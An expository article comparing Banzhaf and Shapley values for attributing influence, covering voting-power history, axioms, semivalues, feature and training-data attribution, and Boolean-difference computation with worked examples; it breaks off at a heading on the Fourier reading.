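# Banzhaf values as an alternative to Shapley values for attributing influence in learned models, and when they can be computed exactly

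## What does it mean for an input to be pivotal?

The Banzhaf value measures how much one input matters to an outcome that many inputs produce together. It is the average change in the outcome when that input is added, taken over every combination of the other inputs. If the outcome is yes or no, and adding an input never turns a yes into a no, the Banzhaf value is the share of combinations in which adding the input turns a no into a yes. The input is called pivotal in those combinations.

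The Banzhaf value began in the study of voting. Machine-learning researchers now use it to score the features behind a model's prediction and the examples in a training set, usually as an alternative to the better-known Shapley value. The Shapley value averages the same changes over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

### Weight is not power

*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) starts with a council of three members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members form a majority and no member has one alone, so each needs exactly one ally. The first member therefore has no advantage over the third, despite holding more than three times as many votes.

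The vocabulary for such cases comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together. The council members are the *players*. A *coalition* is any subset of them, including the empty and full sets, so n players form 2^n coalitions. A *value function* v assigns each coalition S a number v(S). When player i joins S, the change v(S with i) − v(S) is i's *marginal contribution* to S.

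For a voting rule, v(S) is 1 if the members of S can pass a proposal by themselves and 0 if they cannot. Voting theorists normally require the rule to be *monotone*, meaning that adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Every marginal contribution is then 0 or 1, and player i is pivotal for S exactly when i's marginal contribution to S is 1.

Many such rules are *threshold rules*. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The quota is usually written first, so [2; 1, 1, 1] means quota 2 and three weights of 1. That rule has the same winning coalitions as the 48–37–15 council, which is why the percentages are misleading. The United Nations Security Council is also a threshold rule if one ignores abstentions. Napel writes it as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1], with weight 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the ten others.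 Without one permanent member, the remaining fourteen reach only 38, so each permanent member has a veto. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, describe threshold rules as Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. An artificial neuron with non-negative weights, a hard cut-off and inputs of 0 or 1 is also a threshold rule.

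Some monotone rules cannot be reproduced by any set of weights. Napel's examples include the qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU. We can still determine who is pivotal under such rules, because doing so requires only the list of winning coalitions.

### Three inventions of one index

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) credits Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry, with being the first to link a voter's power to the chance of being pivotal, in 1946. The United Nations was new, and Penrose wanted to know how countries of very different sizes should vote in a world assembly. He assumed that all the other voters choose yes or no at random with equal odds, and defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of ending on the winning side exceeds one half. He observed that this excess is half the chance of being pivotal.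 In a short book of 1952 he doubled the definition, which made power equal to that chance. The mainstream literature on voting power barely mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, took up the subject after the Supreme Court ruled in the early 1960s that each person's vote should carry equal worth. In a 1965 article, he attacked weighted voting as a way of complying with these rulings and counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result. He assumed nothing about how likely the combinations were, so he had no reason to count them equally. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), he argued that all combinations are equally likely before anything is known about the issue, and defined voting power as the fraction of them in which a voter can alter the outcome by switching sides. By this measure, a vote cast in New York carried 3.312 times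 as much power under the Electoral College as one cast in some other part of the United States. Banzhaf conceded that this describes the power built into the rules, and that a voter's real chance of deciding a given election may be quite different.

The sociologist James Coleman also rediscovered the idea, apparently without knowing Banzhaf's work. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a RAND paper that appeared in a book in 1971, separated the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it, and counted each possible subset of voters once, regardless of the order of voting. Felsenthal and Machover show that Coleman's two powers combine into Penrose's single one. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, identified formally equivalent theories in other fields, from sociology to electrical engineering.

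### The count, the value and the rescaled score

Three numbers are named after Banzhaf. The *Banzhaf count* of player i is the number of coalitions of the other players for which i is pivotal. The *Banzhaf value* is that count divided by 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions the other players can form. The third, a rescaled score, is the player's count divided by the sum of all players' counts, so the scores add up to 1.

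In the voting rule [3; 2, 1, 1], the quota is 3 and players A, B and C have weights 2, 1 and 1. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. The coalitions A and BC each have weight 2, one short of the quota.

| Player | Coalitions of the others | Pivotal for | Count | Value | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∅, B, C, BC | B, C, BC | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| B | ∅, A, C, AC | A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
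| C | ∅, A, B, AB | A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

A has twice B's weight and is pivotal three times as often. Penrose's identity also holds. The outcome matches A's vote in seven of the eight possible combinations of votes, all except the one where only A votes yes. That fraction, 7/8, exceeds 1/2 by 3/8, which is half of A's pivotal fraction, 3/4. Banzhaf's 1968 fraction includes A's own vote, so it covers all eight combinations. A can flip the outcome in six of them, which again gives 3/4, even though there are twice as many cases.

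The count is a poor basis for comparing games of different sizes. Adding a fourth player with weight 0 changes nothing for A, B and C, but their counts double to 6, 2 and 2 because each coalition of the other players now occurs both with and without the new player. Their values stay the same.

Rescaling causes a subtler error, which Felsenthal and Machover admit to having made in earlier work. Under the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter needs both of the other voters with weight, and has value 1/4. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], it needs any two of the three others, and its value rises to 3/8. But its rescaled score falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because a fourth voter now shares the total, so anyone who reads that score as power will wrongly conclude that the first voter lost influence. The rescaled score also can no longer be read as a probability, which is why Napel advises care with rescaling. For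 learned models, rescaled scores can rank the features of one model, but a comparison between two models should use the unrescaled values.

The literature uses "raw" inconsistently. Rushdi and Rushdi call the undivided count "raw", while *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses "raw Banzhaf value" for the average. With 20 players, the count and the average differ by a factor of 524,288.

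None of this needs a yes-or-no outcome. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give the definition for any value function whatever:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

For a monotone yes-or-no rule, the Banzhaf value is still the pivotal count divided by 2^(n−1). In general, marginal contributions can be fractional or negative, and the value is the average change the player makes. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) regard this simple interpretation, the expected change in a prediction when a feature is added, as one of the main attractions of the Banzhaf value for explaining models.

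### Features as players

A voting rule is already a game, but a trained model is not, because it needs a number for every feature and cannot run on a subset of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to turn a model into a game. For the input whose prediction is being explained, each feature in the coalition keeps its actual value, and each absent feature is given a substitute value. There are three common substitutes.

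- **Baseline:** each absent feature takes its value from one fixed reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data.
- **Marginal:** the absent features take their values from a row drawn at random from the data, and v(S) is the average prediction over such draws.
- **Conditional:** the draws come only from rows that agree with the input on the features present.

The choice can matter more than it seems. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

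| Absent features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Value of feature 1 | Value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional removal, the feature the model ignores gets as much credit as the one it uses, because knowing that feature 2 is 1 reveals that feature 1 is also 1. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect with real data, in a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. This credit comes from the value function, before any averaging over coalitions, so switching to Banzhaf values would not by itself remove it.

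Marginal draws break the links between features. In the toy case, they give the model the input (1, 0), which never occurs, and *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) makes this objection in general. Baselines can be arbitrary. In a linear model that Chen and colleagues work through with an all-zeros baseline, gender scores 0 for a man if the data code men as 0 and −10 if the data code men as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Conditional removal is the hardest of the three to carry out, because few rows match on many features at once, and very few match exactly on even one continuous feature, such as a height of 5.879 feet.

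Researchers have not settled whether to prefer conditional or marginal removal. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Two years later the same three, writing with Chen, recommended conditional removal for finding what information a prediction depends on and marginal removal for finding what the model's formula depends on. The later advice is more useful because it ties the choice to the question being asked. *Verified SHAP* (2026) treats marginal removal as standard for neural networks. A feature's Banzhaf value means little unless the removal rule is stated with it.

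### Training examples as players

The same definition applies to data when the players are training examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give test accuracy and negative loss as the typical measures. Removing a player simply means leaving that example out of the training set. However, computing each v(S) takes a training run, and 20 examples already form 1,048,576 coalitions.

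Monotonicity usually fails too, because a bad example can make a model worse. For example, suppose a learner predicts the more common label in its training set, and "no" if there is a tie or no data. The training examples are a and b, both labelled "yes", and c, labelled "no". The only test case has the true label "yes", and v(S) is 1 if the learner trained on S predicts it correctly and 0 otherwise.

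The learner succeeds on {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and fails on the other four coalitions. Example a turns failure into success when it joins the empty set or {b, c}, and changes nothing when it joins {b} or {c}, so its value is 2/4 = 1/2. Example b has the same value by symmetry. Example c turns success into failure when it joins {a} or {b}, and changes nothing when it joins the empty set or {a, b}, so its value is −1/2. All three examples change the outcome in two coalitions out of four, but a and b have positive values because they help, while c has a negative value because it hurts. The Banzhaf value is therefore no longer a simple count of pivotal cases. In another game, an example could help in some coalitions and hurt in as many others, and its value would be zero even though it is sometimes pivotal.

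### A question about the rule, or about one case

The voting indices and the feature scores look alike but measure different things. Covert and colleagues call an explanation *local* if it concerns an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. In a linear model, for example, a feature's coefficient describes the model in general, while the coefficient times a patient's measurement describes the feature's contribution to that patient's prediction.

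Penrose and Banzhaf asked how often each input of a Boolean function is pivotal over all 2^n settings. For the rule [3; 2, 1, 1], these global values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. If the same rule is used as a small classifier with three yes-or-no features, we can also ask which features matter for a particular input, such as A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, with all zeros as the baseline. Feature C already equals its baseline, so adding it to a coalition changes nothing. The output is 1 exactly when the coalition contains both A and B, so each of these is pivotal in half of the coalitions of the other features. The local values are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which doubles B's value and lowers A's even though the rule is the same. For the input (0, 1, 1), all three local values are 0 because no coalition reaches the quota.

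The two questions coincide only for the input (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros, where a feature is present exactly when it is 1. In every other case, the local question defines a new game. With a fixed baseline and a Boolean model, that game is a Boolean function whose n inputs record which features are present, so a method that counts pivotal cases for the global question can also count them for the local one. For marginal removal with a finite set of reference rows, Chen and colleagues note that the value function is the mean of the baseline value functions, one for each row. The Banzhaf values can be averaged over the rows in the same way. This averaging doesn't work for conditional removal, because the rows it draws from change with the coalition.

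## How does the Banzhaf value differ from the Shapley value?

The Shapley value averages the same marginal contributions as the Banzhaf value, but with different weights. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each player gets credit for the change in v when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the aim was to define the payoff a player can expect from a game.

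The three voters under the voting rule [3; 2, 1, 1] can be ordered in six ways. A brings the total weight to at least the quota in four of them (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), B only in ABC, and C only in ACB. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with Banzhaf values of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

Different orders can lead to the same coalition. For example, A finds B and C already present in both BCA and CBA. In general, the s players of a coalition S can arrive before player i in s! orders, and the remaining n − s − 1 players can arrive after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. This turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

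The Shapley value of i is the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf formula differs from the Shapley formula only in the first bracket, which is 1/2^(n−1) for every S. The two sets of weights for player A are as follows.

| Coalition A joins | Marginal contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
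| B | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| BC | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A's value | | 2/3 | 3/4 |

### Equal weight for sizes, or for coalitions

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, 1/n, and splits it equally among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so each size's total weight is proportional to the number of coalitions of that size. For five voters, Napel calculates a Shapley weight of 1/5 for the empty coalition and 1/30 for each coalition of two. The Banzhaf weight is 1/16 for both.

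The difference between the two weightings grows with the number of players. With 100 other players, about 96% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 60 players, because most subsets of a large set contain roughly half of it. Only about 21% of the Shapley weight falls on coalitions of those sizes. The Shapley value puts 1/101 of its weight on the empty coalition and another 1/101 on the coalition of all 100 others, while the Banzhaf value puts 1/2^100 on each. So when there are many features, a feature's Banzhaf value hardly depends on what happens when it is added to a blank input or deleted from a complete one.

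In a simple majority vote among 101 equal voters, the Banzhaf values add up to about 8, while the Shapley values add up to 1. A voter is pivotal only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens in about 8% of the coalitions they can form. Each voter therefore has a Banzhaf value of about 0.08, compared with a Shapley value of 1/101.

### The axioms

Game theorists usually compare the two values by their axioms, the general conditions each satisfies. Both values are *linear*, so if one model's output is the sum of two others', a feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two, and doubling the output doubles the score. Both are also *symmetric*, so two players get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither. Both give zero to a *null player*, whose arrival never changes v.

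The Shapley value also satisfies *efficiency*, which means that the scores add up to the value of all players together minus the value of none. As players join in any single order, v goes from its value for the empty coalition to its value for the full one, so the players' credits add up to the difference. Each player's score is the average of their credits over all orders, so the scores add up to the same difference.

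Shapley proved that no other value meets all four conditions. The proof relies on *unanimity games*, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some fixed group and 0 otherwise. Every game whose empty coalition is worth 0 is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games (Feys, 2026, *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*), so by linearity the scores in unanimity games determine the scores in all the others. In a unanimity game, players outside the group are null and get 0. Symmetry and efficiency then force each of the group's t members to get 1/t (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

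The Banzhaf value fails efficiency, since its scores for [3; 2, 1, 1] add up to 5/4 rather than 1. It does satisfy *2-efficiency*, a condition the game theorist Ehud Lehrer used to characterise it in 1988. This means that if we merge players i and j, so that j is present exactly when i is (Casajus 2010, *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*), the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values.

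If B and C merge in [3; 2, 1, 1], the new player has weight 2. It and A now need each other to reach the quota, so each has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. B and C each had a Banzhaf value of 1/4 before merging, so their total stays at 1/2. Their Shapley values added up to 1/3, so merging raises that total to 1/2.

The Banzhaf value has 2-efficiency because it weights all coalitions equally. Take a coalition S that contains neither i nor j, and add the two players' scores. The term v(S with i) enters i's score with a plus sign, when i joins S, and j's score with a minus sign, when j joins S with i. With equal weights these cancel, as do the two terms for v(S with j). This leaves the difference in value between S with both players and S alone, which is the merged player's marginal contribution. Under Shapley weights the terms do not generally cancel, because S and S with i have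 different sizes. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) states that the Shapley value is the only average of this kind with efficiency, and the Banzhaf value is the only one with 2-efficiency.

Casajus proved that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both 2-efficiency and the condition that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. Lehrer had also assumed symmetry, but it follows from these two conditions.

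For a model, 2-efficiency means that a location stored as latitude and longitude gets the same total Banzhaf value whether an analyst treats it as two features or as one. The guarantee covers only the merged pair, so other features' values can change. For example, A's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when B and C merge, although A's weight stays the same. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using power indices to explain AI systems, warns that different groupings of the features produce different games, whose scores are not directly comparable.

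### Everything that remains without efficiency

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, a 1979 discussion paper published in a journal in 1981, Dubey, Neyman and Weber asked which values remain possible if efficiency is not required. They defined a *semivalue* by four conditions: it is linear, it is symmetric, it gives no player a negative score in a monotone game, and if each player always adds a fixed amount, it gives each player that amount as a score. The condition on monotone games must be stated separately because, without efficiency, the other conditions don't rule out negative weights.

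For a fixed number of players, the semivalues are exactly the weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions in which the weights are non-negative and depend only on coalition size. The *leave-one-out* score, v(all players) − v(all except i), is a semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest coalition player i can join. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) describe it as a simple measure of a training example's worth that many experiments have found tells good data from bad less well than the alternatives do.

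When the number of players can vary, the theorem is easier to picture in terms of arrival times. Suppose the other players arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1. A player who arrives at time x then finds each of them already present with probability x. Every semivalue is the player's expected marginal contribution to those already present, under some distribution of x. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value. Fixing x at 1/2 makes each other player equally likely to be present or absent, which gives the Banzhaf value. Fixing x at 1 gives leave-one-out, and fixing it at some other number gives a *weighted Banzhaf value*.

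Napel reports a parallel result for voting by the mathematician Philip Straffin. If all voters support a proposal with the same probability, and that probability is uniformly random, a voter's chance of being pivotal is the Shapley value. If each voter has a separate random probability, the chance is the Banzhaf value. Proposals that nearly everyone likes or nearly everyone dislikes are common in the first model and very rare in the second, at least when there are many voters.

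The random arrivals also explain the total of 8 in the majority example. Dubey and colleagues proved that a semivalue can be continuous only if the distribution of x has a bounded density. Continuity here keeps the total score in a monotone game within a fixed multiple of v(all players). The Banzhaf value concentrates x on a single point, so its total has no such limit and is about 80 for simple majority among 10,001 voters.

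### When a result needs every one of t features

The Banzhaf values can also add up to far less than efficiency requires. If a rule needs all of t particular players and ignores the rest, each of the t is pivotal exactly when the other t − 1 have already arrived, which has probability x^(t−1). Averaging over a uniform x gives a Shapley value of 1/t, and setting x to 1/2 gives a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−t). Efficiency requires an average of 1/t for every t, and only the uniform distribution gives those averages, so the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

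*A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (Ryzák and Kroupa, 2026) derives the Banzhaf value by counting the coalitions for which the player is pivotal. Such a coalition must contain the other t − 1 required players and may contain any of the n − t players that do not affect the rule. The player is therefore pivotal for 2^(n−t) of the 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other players.

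| Players required | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |

The same figures apply if any one of t players is enough, because a player is then pivotal only when the other t − 1 are all absent.

Banzhaf and Shapley values can rank features differently when a prediction depends on many features jointly. Suppose a model's output is 0 when every feature is absent, rises by 1 if all ten features of a group are present, and rises by 0.01 if an eleventh feature is present. With every feature present, the output is 1.01, and the group accounts for 99% of it. Each feature in the group has a Shapley value of 0.1 but a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. The eleventh feature has a value of 0.01 under both methods, so it ranks last by Shapley value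 and first by Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value is the better choice whenever a model may depend on long conjunctions, such as a rule that approves a loan only if ten checks all pass. The Banzhaf value includes each feature independently with probability one half, so the other features in a long conjunction are rarely all present, and adding one feature rarely changes the output. The resulting low scores correctly measure this average effect, but they would badly mislead someone asking what produced a particular output.

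### Do the scores have to add up?

Dubey and colleagues called efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but not for describing the prospects of playing a role in a game. Most of the dispute about explaining models depends on the same distinction.

Some uses need scores that, added to a baseline, give the prediction. Shapley values have this property, called efficiency, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* writes a prediction as v(∅), the output with every feature absent, plus the Shapley values of the features. A lender that tells applicants how many points each feature added or removed needs those points to account for the final score. Karczmarz and colleagues, who favour Banzhaf values, quote an earlier argument that efficiency is clearly desirable when the numbers themselves matter, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit record. Dividing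 a joint cost among its users is a similar case.

However, adding up to the total (efficiency) is a weak guarantee by itself. Feys discusses the *equal-division* value, which gives every player v(all players)/n. It is efficient but provides no information about which player did what. The Shapley value is suited to itemising a total because it combines efficiency with the null-player condition and symmetry.

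Karczmarz and colleagues object that the Shapley value achieves efficiency by making the score depend on orders of the features, which have no order. They ask why the feature vector (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Shapley value can be defined without orders. We get exactly the same weights if we pick a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random coalition of that size. It is harder to justify giving every size equal weight. The Banzhaf value needs a similar justification, because it assumes that each feature is independently present or absent with equal probability, and features do not go missing that way.

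The case for efficiency is weaker in data valuation. Following Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, Wang and Jia argue that it is inessential there because v usually measures accuracy rather than money, and because many applications use only the ranking. For instance, cleaning a dataset involves discarding the lowest-ranked examples, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which examples those are. Wang and Jia favor the Banzhaf value because it is robust to noise in training. But they also mention paying people for their data as a use of data valuation, and dividing a fixed budget does require shares that add up to the total.

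If only the ranking matters, the choice between the two values often makes no difference. Napel explains that if replacing player j with player i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, neither value ranks i below j. In a threshold rule, this condition holds whenever i's weight is at least j's, so the two values never rank players in opposite orders. Karczmarz and colleagues found that the two values gave nearly the same feature rankings on tree models.

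The two values can rank a pair of players differently only if each player is more useful than the other in some coalitions, as in the example of the ten features and the eleventh. This can also happen under a yes-or-no rule. Napel cites a case from Straffin in which a proposal must pass two committees. The first has four equal members and needs two of them to approve. The second has one member with weight 2 and three with weight 1, and needs a total weight of 3 to approve.

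| Player | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the first committee | 0.188 | 0.093 |
| Weight-1 member of the second committee | 0.172 | 0.105 |

Each member of the first committee is pivotal in 24 of 128 coalitions, compared with 22 for each weight-1 member of the second. But the weight-1 members are pivotal in more of the large coalitions, which carry extra Shapley weight. The agreement between the Banzhaf and Shapley values on single threshold rules therefore does not extend to combinations of them. A small neural network could compute this combined rule with one threshold unit for each committee and an output unit that requires both.

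Even the Shapley value does not guarantee a good ranking of features. One common test adds features from the highest-ranked down and measures how quickly the model's output rises. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that the Shapley value is unreliable for maximising this measure and attributes this to its linearity. The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency but is still linear, so it does not remove this cause of unreliability.

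### What rescaling repairs

An obvious compromise is to rescale the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the total being divided. This works well for many voting rules. In Napel's example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the Banzhaf values add up to 25/16. After rescaling, they are 0.44, 0.20 and 0.12 for weights 35, 20 and 15, close to the Shapley values of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.117.

However, rescaling multiplies every score by the same number, so it cannot undo the effect of the equal weights on the ranking. In the example with eleven features, the Banzhaf values add up to about 0.03 and the required total is 1.01, so the multiplier is about 34. This raises the eleventh feature's score from 0.01, which is exactly what the feature adds to every coalition, to 0.34. Each feature in the group gets 0.067, so the ranking is still the opposite of the Shapley one.

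Rescaling also breaks 2-efficiency. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the rescaled scores of B and C add up to 1/5 + 1/5 = 2/5, but the player formed by merging them gets 1/2. Rescaling breaks linearity too, because the multiplier changes from one game to the next.

When v is not monotone, rescaling can reduce every Banzhaf score to 0. Naudot and colleagues use a game with three features in which a coalition is worth 0 if it is empty, complete or consists of feature 1 alone, and 1 otherwise. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, but the required total is 0, so the multiplier and all the rescaled scores are 0. The Shapley values, −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, add up to 0 and still separate feature 1 from the others. In other games the Banzhaf total and the required total have opposite signs, so the multiplier is negative and reverses the ranking.

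It is safer to leave Banzhaf values unscaled, so that each remains an average change in the output, and to report the difference between their sum and the required total separately. In the example with eleven features, that difference is 0.98 out of 1.01, so the scores leave most of the output unexplained. A difference of zero is less informative, because it also occurs when a rule needs two features together and each has a value of 1/2.

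## What does the Boolean difference count?

The tables so far list every coalition, and such a list for 40 players would have about a trillion rows. If we have a yes-or-no rule as a formula, we can instead derive a second formula that is true exactly where a given player is pivotal, and count the settings that make it true. Circuit designers call this second formula the *Boolean difference*. For a rule f and an input x, it is

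f(x=1) ⊕ f(x=0).

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. The input x no longer appears in the result, so the difference is a function of the other n − 1 inputs. The whole procedure takes three steps:

1. Restrict f twice, once by setting x to 1 and once by setting x to 0.
2. Combine the two restricted functions by XOR.
3. Count the settings of the other inputs at which the result is 1.

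Yamamoto (2012) connected the two ideas in *Banzhaf Index and Boolean Difference*. In *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices*, Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) treat differencing and counting as separate operations and look for ways to simplify each. They also note that the result closely resembles Birnbaum importance, which reliability engineers use to measure how much a system depends on one component.

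The voting rule [3; 2, 1, 1] passes a proposal if A and at least one of B and C support it. Its formula is A(B ∨ C), where ∨ means "or" and letters side by side mean "and". Setting A to 1 leaves B ∨ C, and setting A to 0 leaves 0. Their XOR is B ∨ C, which is true in three of the four settings of B and C, so A's count is 3. Setting B to 1 leaves A, and setting B to 0 leaves AC. These differ only when A is 1 and C is 0, so B's count is 1. Both counts match the ones we got by listing coalitions.

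A player whose Boolean difference is 0 everywhere has no power. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions, gives the voting weights from the county board in Nassau County, New York, that Banzhaf sued: 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three largest members have at least 59 votes together, while one of them with all three smaller members has at most 56. The rule is therefore a majority vote among the three largest members, and the difference for each of the other three is 0 everywhere. The member with weight 21 is never pivotal, even though the member with weight 28 is pivotal in half of the ways the others can vote.

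### Why subtraction is enough for a monotone rule

If f is monotone, f(x=1) is never below f(x=0). The two bits are then either equal, in which case their XOR and their ordinary difference are both 0, or they are 1 and 0, in which case both are 1. Adding up over all settings of the other inputs gives

count of the Boolean difference = count of f(x=1) − count of f(x=0).

The right-hand side sums x's marginal contributions over every coalition of the others. For a monotone rule, this sum is the Banzhaf count.

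The subtraction can be rewritten to need fewer counts. Every setting that makes f true has x equal to either 1 or 0, so the two restricted counts add up to the count of f. Rushdi and Rushdi use this to rewrite the Banzhaf count as twice the count of f(x=1) minus the count of f. The count of f is the same for every player, so n players need n + 1 counts instead of 2n. In [3; 2, 1, 1], f has three winning coalitions. With A set to 1 there are three true settings, which gives 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. With B set to 1 there are two, which gives 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.

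### When flips go both ways

If a rule isn't monotone, adding x can turn a no into a yes in some settings and a yes into a no in others. Let U be the number of upward flips and D the number of downward flips. The Boolean difference counts U + D because XOR ignores the direction of a change, while the subtraction gives U − D. Dividing U + D by 2^(n−1) gives the *influence* of x, and dividing U − D by 2^(n−1) gives its Banzhaf value. The two are equal for monotone rules because D is 0.

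Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems*, study a case where they differ. Three voters decide by majority, but A and B refuse to join the same coalition, so any coalition containing both counts as losing. Only {A, C} and {B, C} win. Adding A to {C} turns a loss into a win, but adding A to {B, C} turns a win into a loss.

| Voter | Upward flips | Downward flips | Boolean difference count | Upward minus downward |
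|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Rushdi and Rushdi count only the upward flips in this situation and report powers of 1, 1 and 2. Their count differs from both influence, which is equal for all three voters, and the Banzhaf value, which is zero for A and B. In a paper, "the Banzhaf index" of a rule like this one could mean the upward flips, the Boolean difference count, or the upward flips minus the downward ones.

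The extreme case is the *parity function*, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Flipping any input always changes the output, so every input has influence 1. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch et al., 2023) derives this from its axioms for importance measures. But with two or more inputs, changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half, so every Banzhaf value is 0. For example, a fraud check that raises an alarm exactly when two yes-or-no fields disagree uses only those two fields, yet both have a Banzhaf value of 0.

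Switching to the Shapley value doesn't reliably solve this problem. By symmetry and efficiency, each of a parity function's n inputs gets an equal share of the output with all inputs present minus the output with none. That share is 1/n if n is odd and 0 if n is even. The two fields in the fraud check therefore still get 0, but adding a third field to the parity would give all three 1/3.

Cancellation requires an input to cause flips in both directions, which is impossible in some models. O'Donnell calls a function *unate* in an input if the flips that input causes are all up or all down. The size of the Banzhaf value then equals the influence, and its sign gives the direction. Otherwise the size of the Banzhaf value is strictly less than the influence. Threshold functions are unate in every input, even when some weights are negative, so a single artificial neuron with a hard cut-off cannot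 produce cancellation. This remains true when we explain one of its predictions against a fixed baseline, because making a feature present then adds a fixed amount to the neuron's weighted sum. Two such neurons feeding a third can compute the parity of two inputs, so cancellation is possible even in the smallest multi-layer networks.

Anyone scoring the features of a learned model should distinguish the Banzhaf value from influence, because learned models are seldom monotone, or even unate. The names used in the literature can obscure the difference. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) treats the two as one quantity, which is harmless there because its functions are monotone, and O'Donnell notes that influence in general is sometimes called the "Banzhaf index". Marichal and Mathonet (2014) distinguish them in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*.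 Influence is 0 only when the model ignores a feature completely, so it is the number to report if the question is whether the model ever responds to that feature. The Banzhaf value measures the average direction and size of the response.

For a model that outputs probabilities, we must also choose how to measure the size of a change in the output. Marichal and Mathonet's influence of a single input is the average absolute change, while O'Donnell's version for real-valued functions averages the squared change, up to a constant factor. The two measures are proportional for yes-or-no outputs but can rank features differently for other outputs. Suppose one feature always changes the output by 0.1, and another changes it by 0.8 in a tenth of the settings and otherwise not at all. The first has the larger average absolute change (0.1 against 0.08), but the second has the larger average squared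 change (0.064 against 0.01).

### The Fourier reading

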